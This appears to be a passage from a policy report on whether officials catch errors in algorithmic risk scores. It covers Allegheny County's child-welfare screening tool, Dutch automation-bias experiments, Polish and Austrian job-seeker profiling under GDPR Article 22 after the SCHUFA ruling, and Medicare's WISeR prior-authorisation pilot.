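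Several other people had power over these decisions. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the models under a contract with the county. The county owns the records, set the rule for mandatory flags, and can change the tool or stop using it. The tool's second version dropped public benefits data and added birth records. A judge has to approve a child's removal from home, so the screener's decision is an early step, but if the screener and supervisor dismiss a report, the family is not investigated.

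### The wrong scores

The fault was in the database queries that fed the models. Some wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared both the original and corrected scores with what staff decided. They studied reports up to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families it was already investigating. This left 27,575 child records from 11,802 reports.

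Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among reports with the same displayed score, staff investigated those with correct scores and those with incorrect scores at different rates, so they were not following the screen blindly.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports with a mandatory flag on the screen | 66% |
| Reports with a mandatory flag only because of wrong data | 57% |
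| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | Around 30% |

Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports that should have had a mandatory flag, they investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only near the top of the scale.

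It is less reassuring that staff still investigated 57% of the reports with a false mandatory flag. They dismissed the other 43%, compared with 34% of all flagged reports, so they noticed something was wrong in some cases. Not all of these investigations were errors, because the "correct" score is only what the model would have produced from the right data, and a family with a correct score of 17 may well need a visit.

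Social workers' later decisions support the screeners' judgement. A social worker visits each family the county investigates and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. This suggests the screeners had picked out families who seemed to the social workers to need help.

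The method could exaggerate the staff's skill because the recalculated scores also reflect later changes to a family's file, such as naming a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation led staff to update the file in a way that raised the score, the original score would look too low and staff would look perceptive for having investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

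Earlier data make it unlikely that the results came from staff ignoring the tool. Before August 2016, the county investigated 58% of the reports that would have received a mandatory flag under the correct scores. Afterwards, it investigated 71%. The tool changed which families the county investigated, but the share of all reports it investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because it was already investigating as many as it had staff for.

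### What else the screeners knew

The screeners had heard the call, which the models had not used, and could open the county's records themselves. The fault affected the data going into the models but not the records. A screener who saw a score of 12 could therefore find three earlier reports in the file and realise that the score was too low.

The screeners had also done the job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would be as good at spotting wrong scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, offers some evidence that they might not be. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had learned the job before the tool arrived. This could mean that newer workers defer to the score, but closer agreement is not necessarily worse, since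 the scores are often right.

By 2026 the tool had been in use for ten years, so probably few of the remaining screeners had learned to work without it. The findings from 2016 and 2017 may therefore overstate how well current staff catch wrong scores. The county could test this by including wrong scores in a training exercise.

The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. If the tool had listed "no previous reports", a busy screener might have believed it.

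### What the tool would have done alone

Cheng and colleagues compared the county's real decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Their simulation sent every report with a correct score of 15 or more to investigation and dismissed the rest. The county has never used the tool this way, but critics worry that a future administration might, perhaps to save money.

They first reported that the tool alone would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool had investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. The county then told them that the data contained errors, including duplicate identities for some children, and sent a corrected set. The table uses the new results, which cover 35,697 child records from after the tool's introduction and appear in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial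 Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

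The main finding held on the corrected data, but the simulated tool and staff no longer selected similar numbers of children for investigation. Cheng and colleagues had chosen 15 as the cut-off partly to keep those numbers similar. After the correction, the tool would have selected roughly 59% of Black and white children combined, while staff selected 47%. The larger number of investigations could explain some of the difference between the gaps, but probably not all of it, because a rule that followed only the mandatory flags would have selected far fewer children than staff did and still produced a wider gap.

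The first two rows limit what the study can show about the tool. Staff with the tool produced a much smaller racial gap in investigation rates than the tool would have alone, but almost the same gap as staff without it. This gap also does not prove unfair treatment, since more children in one group may be in danger, and the study could not establish how large the gap should be.

In the uncorrected data, the tool alone seemed more accurate than staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the corrected data, staff were ahead by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is better. They had counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child later went into care or someone soon reported the child again. But an investigation can lead to a child's removal, and dismissing a report may make another one more likely, so a decision's effects partly determine whether it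 counts as accurate.

The researchers also observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Staff said they looked at the whole report and adjusted for things the tool handled badly. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an article about the study, describes a worker who used criminal and medical records only to look for signs of drug abuse. The worker said a prison term from ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

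This may help explain the smaller gap if Black parents are more likely to have old records of this kind, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data. Staff also departed from the tool in both directions when handling reports about Black families. About 16% of all the Black children in the original data faced an investigation that the tool alone would not have started, and about 22% avoided one that it would have started.

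### The critics and the county

Correcting scores is of limited use if the tool's design is unfair. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), examined choices made by the tool's designers. According to the ACLU of Florida, the auditors found that the tool could rate households with a disabled resident as higher risk. They also found that the county could have calculated or displayed the scores in less discriminatory ways without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

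The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations, lists other criticisms from the audit, such as the collection of too much data and the lack of a way to amend old records. HRDAG (2023) quotes the auditors' warning that some factors place families under "permanent suspicion". For example, a parent who had mental health treatment years ago cannot remove it from her history. HRDAG also reports that the federal Justice Department became concerned about the tool's effect on parents with disabilities.

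A screener can decide that the old treatment is irrelevant, as the worker in the interviews did with the prison term. The parent cannot make that argument herself and depends on the screener to notice the problem, because families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, according to a press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center.

The ACLU says the county and the tool's designers never responded to its request for comments on its analysis. The county has answered other critics. In January 2018 it published a reply to an article by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, saying the article contained "numerous inaccuracies". It has also commissioned several evaluations and an ethical review. The ethical review found the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the previous approach.

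The county's strongest argument is that screening was worse without the tool. Staff had used no structured risk assessment, and reading the hundreds of items the county might hold on a family would have taken them a long time. Allegheny County DHS cites research in which the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. It also cites an estimate that, among families the county investigated, the gap in removals fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

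These figures cover only some of the reports, so they are compatible with the small change in the overall gap. They do not necessarily mean that fewer Black families were investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, for reports that should have had a mandatory flag, investigations increased for both races but slightly more for white children, which can close a gap. Some would welcome the increase as better protection for children, but others would see it as a wider use of an intrusive power.

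Cheng and colleagues summarise an independent Stanford evaluation of the tool's first version. It found that decisions to investigate became more accurate, while decisions to dismiss may have become slightly less so. The racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the gap in accuracy may have widened. Allegheny County DHS's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use at the end of October 2026.

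### The case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that officials can usually correct bad advice as Allegheny's screeners did. Some of the 41 policies he surveys concern the Allegheny tool, and 20 are laws or bills restricting decisions made "solely" by a computer. The policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research on people and algorithms suggests people cannot reliably provide it.

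He argues that this makes the policies worse than useless. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a low-ranking official will check it, and the supplier and managers can then blame that official for errors she had little chance of catching.

Green would require the agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

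Allegheny County consulted the public and commissioned outside evaluations, which is more than most agencies do. But the best evidence that its staff could catch wrong scores came from an accidental fault and was published more than three years after the tool went live. Green's proposal would have required the county to test, before any family received a score, whether screeners could catch wrong ones. The county could have done this fairly cheaply by giving screeners old reports with some of the scores changed.

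The case for Green's proposal does not depend on oversight always failing. Even if oversight works in some offices, an agency still needs to find out whether it works in its own.

### The Dutch experiments

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from aviation and medicine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for it in a public-sector decision. They asked Dutch participants to imagine that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. They told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that human consultants had.

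The two kinds of evidence always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so a participant who dismissed her gave more weight to the score than to the personnel officer's account.

In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, only 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the consultants'. Most participants in both groups dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The experiment therefore detected no extra deference to the algorithm. Given the uncertainty range, the odds of following the algorithm could be anywhere from 42% lower to 58% higher than the odds of following the consultants.

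The second experiment, with 904 people, changed the surname of the teacher with the lowest score from a typical Dutch one to a Moroccan one for some participants. Participants of Dutch descent were more likely to follow the low score if she seemed to be Moroccan-Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The effect was no stronger for the algorithm than for the consultants.

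Auditors cannot detect selective adherence from an overall override rate. Officials could reject 30% of a system's recommendations, which looks like independent judgement, but reject the harsh ones mainly for people who resemble themselves. An auditor needs to count overrides separately for each group, and to separate those that made the decision harsher from those that made it more lenient.

The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, the tax authority had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk, and the resulting decisions discriminated against minorities. The civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

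This is plausible, but the experiment did not test any civil servants before the scandal for comparison. Those it did test may always have behaved differently from the public, or may have realised what the researchers were testing when they saw the surname. Even if the scandal did make them more careful, the effect might fade.

The task was also unusually easy. The contradictory evidence appeared beside the score in a short table, and nobody had to justify ignoring the score. A British asylum caseworker may have to find the contradiction on page 34 of a transcript. The experiments show that people do not automatically follow a score when the evidence against it is in front of them, but they are a weak test of whether people would look for that evidence.

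### Judges and risk scores

Judges in the United States often see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider such scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2018 study by Stevenson, who compared detention before and after the change. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years as judges followed the recommendations less often.

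Judges also overrode low scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. A separate study by Albright, which Cheng and colleagues discuss, found that the racial gap was wider when judges had the scores than it was before the reform or would have been under the recommendations alone. In Allegheny, staff decisions produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. Officials in both places departed from the software, so the freedom to override it does not by itself determine whether decisions become fairer.

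A study of Maryland courts, where officials had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences, is closer to the Allegheny fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Allegheny's screeners were better at catching scores that were too low, so it is unsafe to assume that officials everywhere miss the same kind of error.

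### A field experiment from 2025

Simulations and before-and-after comparisons leave room for other explanations, such as a change in which families people report. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared decisions made with and without access to a risk score. Access reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations among children with low scores.

The researchers suggest that workers without a score may compare a Black child with a stereotype of Black families. A low score could prompt them to compare the child with other low-risk children. Workers also told the researchers they wanted to treat families more equally, which may have made them receptive to the score. The researchers recommend testing the effect in places with different families and staff beliefs.

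In this experiment, the tool reduced a racial gap that staff created when they worked alone, whereas in Allegheny County, staff seem to have reduced a gap that the tool alone would have created. Both could happen in the same office, with the score offsetting a worker's prejudice in some cases and the worker correcting a bad score in others.

### Why the results differ

Whether officials correct bad advice probably depends more on independent information than on anything else, because even a sceptical official cannot correct an error she has no way of seeing. Allegheny's screeners had the call and the original records, and the Dutch participants had the personnel officer's evaluation. HMRC staff who suspended Child Benefit without checking the payroll records had much less evidence to weigh against a missing return flight.

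A screener also needs time to use the information. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review links complex tasks and time pressure with greater reliance on software. Allegheny County's procedure helps because screeners form their own view before they see the score. An agency that wants to save time may be tempted to show the score first and let staff skip most of the file, which would remove this safeguard even though staff could still override the score.

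Training and experience matter for a similar reason. A screener who has handled hundreds of calls without a score knows what a worrying file looks like. New staff could get some of the same experience if the agency regularly gave them cases with the score hidden and then discussed any disagreement. This would take staff time, but it would give managers a continuing measure of how well screeners judge cases without the score.

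How people respond to an algorithm's advice may depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that automation bias appears mostly in studies of diagnosis or equipment failure, where there is a correct answer that people could in principle discover. Research on forecasts of human behaviour, such as whether a defendant will return to court, has more often found that people ignore good advice after seeing the software make mistakes.

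Incentives affect which errors people correct. A screener who dismisses a report about a child who later suffers serious harm may face public blame, while an unnecessary investigation is less likely to make the news. This could explain why Allegheny's staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Fear of blame may also have influenced ICE officers, who often rejected recommendations to release people but almost never rejected recommendations to detain them.

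The formal requirements for disagreeing with the algorithm seem to have mattered less in Allegheny County than one might expect. Staff needed a supervisor's approval and a documented reason to dismiss a report with a mandatory flag, but they still dismissed about a third of these reports. Cheng and colleagues give a lower figure of 21%, based on data that the county later corrected. The uncorrected data overstated how many children the county had investigated, so the true figure was probably higher.

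The limit on investigations may have made it easier for officials to disagree with the algorithm. The county could visit only so many families, so accepting a doubtful flag meant leaving out another family. An official with no such limit can accept every recommendation without giving anything up. This may be true of ICE when it has enough detention beds, and of a benefits office that loses nothing by suspending one more payment.

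These experiments all tested scores or numerical recommendations, and their results may not carry over to officials who use language models. An official who sees a score of 12 knows that it leaves out almost everything and may open the file to learn more. A fluent summary contains names, dates and reasons, so she may feel that she has already read the file. To test this, an agency could give caseworkers the same files with an accurate summary, one that contains a false statement, or one that omits a decisive fact. If they caught the false statements but missed the omissions, the agency would know that the right to disagree does not by itself protect applicants from incomplete summaries.

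## When a score counts as the decision in law: job-seeker profiling in Poland and Austria

In Allegheny County, researchers measured how closely hotline staff followed a risk score, because families depended on staff to notice its mistakes. In the European Union, how closely officials follow a score can also determine whether an agency may use it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. The restriction may therefore apply even when an official makes the final decision.

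That ruling concerned credit scores, but two weeks later it reopened a dispute over Austrian software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Poland had used a similar system until 2019.

### Poland's three profiles

Poland's labour ministry introduced profiling in May 2014, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. A job-centre clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer. The software calculated a score from the answers and used it to assign the person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for.

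The clerk could record only certain answers. A question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 permitted answers, as Niklas describes in *Profiling the unemployed*, so someone with two equally serious obstacles had to choose one. About 2% of unemployed people got profile I, 65% profile II and 33% profile III. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the rules classed people in profile III as lacking "employment potential" and excluded them from most back-to-work programmes. Even if a clerk thought a training course would help someone in profile III, that person would usually have needed a different profile to take it.

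AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that Polish law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the profiling software had used their data, to challenge the result or to demand that a human intervene. The Panoptykon Foundation (2016), a Polish digital rights organisation, argued that the system discriminated by using criteria such as disability and where people lived.

The designers of the questionnaire and scoring had far more power over decisions than any clerk and worked largely out of public view. *Changing social citizenship* reports that the tool's operating principles did not go through the normal legislative process and that the government neither published them nor consulted unions and civil society groups about them. Mazur compared the law with the algorithm and found differences that amounted to political decisions. Outsiders also had trouble checking the quality of the scores.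 Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, point out that researchers with restricted access to an algorithm often cannot tell whether its statistical model was sound or its data reliable.

In June 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament had to specify in a statute what personal data the profiling used, rather than leaving this to a minister's regulation. The ruling did not address how much a score may influence a clerk, and parliament could have complied by copying the same questionnaire into a statute. The government abolished profiling instead. Profiling was used from 2014 to 2019, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, 2020).

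### The Austrian model

Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing its own system, the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), in 2016. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, a statistical model estimated the probability that a job seeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The model used the person's age group, gender, country group, education, health limitations, caring duties, occupation, career history and time registered with AMS, along with the state of the regional job market.

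The result put the person in one of three groups. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the support that went with each.

| Predicted prospects | Support |
|---|---|
| High | Help to find a job quickly |
| Medium | Intensive support, with access to all services |
| Low | 90–95% of support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

An adviser was supposed to use the result as the starting point for a conversation with the job seeker, then decide which group the person belonged in. If the job seeker disagreed with the adviser's view of their prospects, the adviser had to record this. The model had no information about motivation, debts, addiction or housing. It also graded education on a three-step scale that stopped at a school-leaving diploma, so an adviser had to consider further qualifications separately.

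AMS controlled most of the other steps. It designed the model, chose what each group would receive and wrote the advisers' instructions. It began a pilot at the end of 2018 and planned to make AMAS compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS, the job-seeker profiling system of the public employment service (AMS), from 1 January 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. Its main objection was that no statute specifically allowed this kind of profiling. It also thought that AMAS breached Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The authority accepted that AMS's internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but thought that the guidelines did not bind AMS and that nobody outside could review compliance with them. Consultations had also become shorter, and the authority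 feared that advisers would routinely adopt the computed result.

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, so it was enough that AMS had clearly told advisers to decide for themselves. The court treated whether they would actually do so as outside the scope of the case. On that reading, Article 22 would not apply even if an adviser with a few minutes for each client copied every result, as long as AMS had instructed her to make her own decision.

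### The SCHUFA judgment

The data protection authority appealed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to decide a German case about credit scores. That case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. A lender had turned down an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA for details of how it had scored her. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

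Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that software produced the scores or that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. It was less clear whether a score could itself be a decision.

The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in English in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

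The main argument for treating the score as a decision was that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would owe the applicant no explanation, because it would only have done preparatory work. The bank might owe her one but couldn't give it, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

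If Article 22 applies, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises it. Public agencies will usually need such a law. That law must provide for measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and it must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Poland's system would probably have failed this test. The score determined the profile, and profile III cut people off from most programmes. Polish law authorised profiling, but it didn't let people contest the result or ask for a human to intervene. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, so the system could have breached it only towards the end of the scheme. Australia's home-care algorithm would be an even clearer case if EU law applied there, since the delegate may not change the level the algorithm produces.

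### The Austrian courts after SCHUFA

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof decided the Austrian appeal on 21 December 2023 and rejected the authority's main objection. Public bodies in Austria need specific statutory permission to interfere with people's data when they exercise state power, but the court held that AMS provides a service when it advises job seekers. AMS cannot compel anyone at this stage, and nobody has a legal right to a particular course. The existing employment statute therefore described the task and the permitted data clearly enough.

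AMS did worse on Article 22. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that an adviser's final say could not by itself take AMAS outside the rule, because the banks in SCHUFA also had the final say over their loans. Even if training and instructions showed that a person's group did not depend on the score alone, the score could still be the decisive influence. The Federal Administrative Court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back for a hearing on these facts.

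Nothing in the employment statute would authorise AMAS if Article 22 applied, and the lower court had not checked whether another legal basis existed. AMS's best chance was therefore to show that advisers did not rely too heavily on the score.

Applying SCHUFA to AMS meant extending the ruling to quite different facts. In the credit case, one company produced the score and another made the decision, and the CJEU worried about a gap in legal protection between them. AMS did both, so a job seeker at least knew whom to ask for an explanation. But the division between a score and a decision can be just as artificial inside one agency.

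On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again. According to PPC Land, it found that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive". Advisers spoke to each job seeker before deciding the group, and they were allowed, and sometimes required, to depart from the computed value. The software could not overwrite their corrections. An adviser could see an explanation of the result and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. AMS also monitored how often advisers changed results, so that managers could step in if an adviser accepted every one, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

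These safeguards look much better than anything Polish job seekers had, but they are weaker as evidence of how advisers behaved. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without using their own judgement. In the passages PPC Land quotes, the court answered by pointing to AMS's guidelines and control mechanisms, which show what AMS expected of its advisers. Records from the pilot showing which results advisers changed, for whom and why, would have been a better answer.

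Such records may no longer have existed. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, at a cost of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said AMS would not revive the project because too much time had passed. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says that the ruling supports continued use of AMAS, but by Kopf's account the system no longer existed. Eurofound adds that the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. The authority's ban had already stopped the system five years earlier, even though a court annulled the ban two weeks before it was due to take effect.

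### What shows that an official "draws strongly" on a score

SCHUFA sets no percentage above which reliance becomes strong. The judgment's German text, which is in the language of the case, uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly". An official may give a score a lot of weight without treating it as decisive, so the choice of word could matter in a borderline case.

The finding that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" after a low score also does not show that the score caused the refusals. An applicant with a low score may have large debts and little income, and a careful banker who never saw the score might refuse her too. The CJEU did not have to investigate this because it took the facts from the German court, but an auditor does.

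The override rate has a similar weakness. Suppose two job centres each process 1,000 people, and advisers at each centre change 30 of the software's recommendations. Suppose also that a later check can establish which group assignments were wrong.

| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations that advisers correct | 27 | 27 |
| Right recommendations that advisers change | 3 | 3 |
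| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 18% |
| People left in the wrong group | 6 | 126 |

The catch rate is the share of the software's wrong recommendations that officials correct. Advisers at Centre A and Centre B override the software at the same rate, but those at Centre A miss few of the errors, while those at Centre B miss most of them.

Even the catch rate does not quite answer the legal question, because Article 22 is about what produced the decision, whether or not the score is accurate. Advisers who followed a model without thinking would be drawing strongly on it even if it were always right. The job seeker would still be harmed, because she would lose the chance to be heard by someone able to change the result, and she couldn't know in advance that the model was right about her.

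The best evidence would come from changing only the score. An auditor could prepare realistic files, show each one to two similar groups of advisers with a different score on the screen, and compare their decisions. If 80% of advisers put a file in the low group when the screen shows "low", and 20% do when it shows "medium", the score's effect is 60 percentage points. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the effect is 10 points. A court would still have to decide how large an effect makes the score count as the decision, but it would have a measure of the score's actual influence.

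The files should include people near the boundary between two groups. Advisers may agree with the software about a recent graduate in a town full of vacancies because the case is easy. Auditors can learn more about how advisers use the score by looking at how they treat someone who only just falls into the low group.

An agency that cannot run such an experiment can still use its ordinary records to check how long advisers spend on a case, what information they have besides the score, and whether they write their own reasons. It can also check whether advisers see the score before or after they first assess the case. Allegheny's screeners assessed a report before they ran the tool, whereas AMS wanted the conversation to start from the computed result. An adviser who sees "low" first may ask different questions from one who has not yet seen a score.

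AMS's plan to monitor corrections was sensible, since an adviser who accepts 500 results in a row deserves a closer look. But making the correction rate a target would be a mistake. If managers expected every adviser to change 5% of results, some would change a few at random to meet the figure, which would make the agency's statistics look better without improving its decisions.

Whether Article 22 applies also depends on how much a job seeker's group affected them. People in AMAS's low group could use at least 90% of support measures, but the rest included expensive specialist training, which could be worth more than all the other measures together to someone who needed to change occupation. An auditor should therefore look at what people in each group received and what happened to those who missed out on training.

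### What the person can find out

If Article 22 applies, Article 15 of the GDPR gives the person a right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The CJEU interpreted this right in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested she could not afford it.

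The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula would not be enough. A company might meet this requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For AMAS, this could mean telling a job seeker that she would have been in the medium group if she had not spent two years out of work. That would help her more than a list of regression weights, because she could point out that the recorded gap was wrong or explain that she had spent it retraining.

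Companies often say their scoring methods are trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that this claim does not automatically entitle them to refuse an explanation. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person scored.

To use this right, a person has to show that there was an automated decision, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) has made that harder in Austria. Its judgment of 11 June 2026 concerned a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments if the score was bad. A lower court thought this entitled the man to an explanation from the credit agency. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed, because nobody had established that the company had made a particular decision about him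 or that the score had strongly influenced it.

A reasonable argument for this approach is that a credit agency might otherwise have to explain automated decisions that never took place. But a customer may not know why a payment option didn't appear on her screen, and the explanation she is seeking may be the best way to find out. To get it, she would first need evidence from the mail-order company, which might have deleted its records by then.

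The judgment also shows why an agency's general statistics may not help an individual. Proof that advisers usually follow a score could persuade a court that a system needs a legal basis under Article 22, but a job seeker who wants an explanation from an Austrian agency also has to connect the score to the decision in her own case. Agencies could make this much easier by recording in every file what score the official saw, when the official saw it and what the official decided.

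### Rules on human involvement in the UK and the EU

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

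The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, advises in its AI guidance that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and has to weigh it against other information. An auditor should also check that the reviewer has enough time, because even a well-trained official with full authority can't do much with a 50-page file in five minutes.

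The Act also relaxes the old restriction by letting organisations automate many significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. Asylum claims are full of such data, so it could matter a great deal whether a caseworker who relies on a machine summary is meaningfully involved. British courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it does not bind them, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU.

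The EU's AI Act regulates how such systems are designed and used. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Agencies must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

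The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that staff must catch, so an agency could give its staff an override button, training and a warning about automation bias without finding out how many errors they correct.

Complying with the AI Act would not settle the question under Article 22 either. An official may be fully able to override a score and still draw strongly on it almost every time. Article 22 also covers any kind of automated processing, whereas a fairly simple regression model like AMAS might fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI.

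Article 22 may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the GDPR along with other laws, according to the newsletter of Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The proposed text would restate Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The contract change would help lenders and insurers more than employment services, which would still need a law that authorises the decision and protects the people it affects.

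## Who controls the model: private reviewers in United States Medicare

In Austria, the public employment service's own advisers reviewed the scores that software gave to job seekers. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, has given a comparable job to private companies. Since January 2026, six companies have used their own software to check whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, and they earn a share of the savings when they refuse payment.

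About half of the 67 million people insured through Medicare have the traditional version, which the government runs, according to The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*. The rest have Medicare Advantage plans from private insurers. These insurers routinely require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get approval before providing a treatment. Traditional Medicare rarely does, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is now testing prior authorisation for more treatments in traditional Medicare through a programme called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR).

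WISeR began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the companies started accepting requests on 5 January, for treatments on or after 15 January. Parsons Behle's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse* lists one company for each state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

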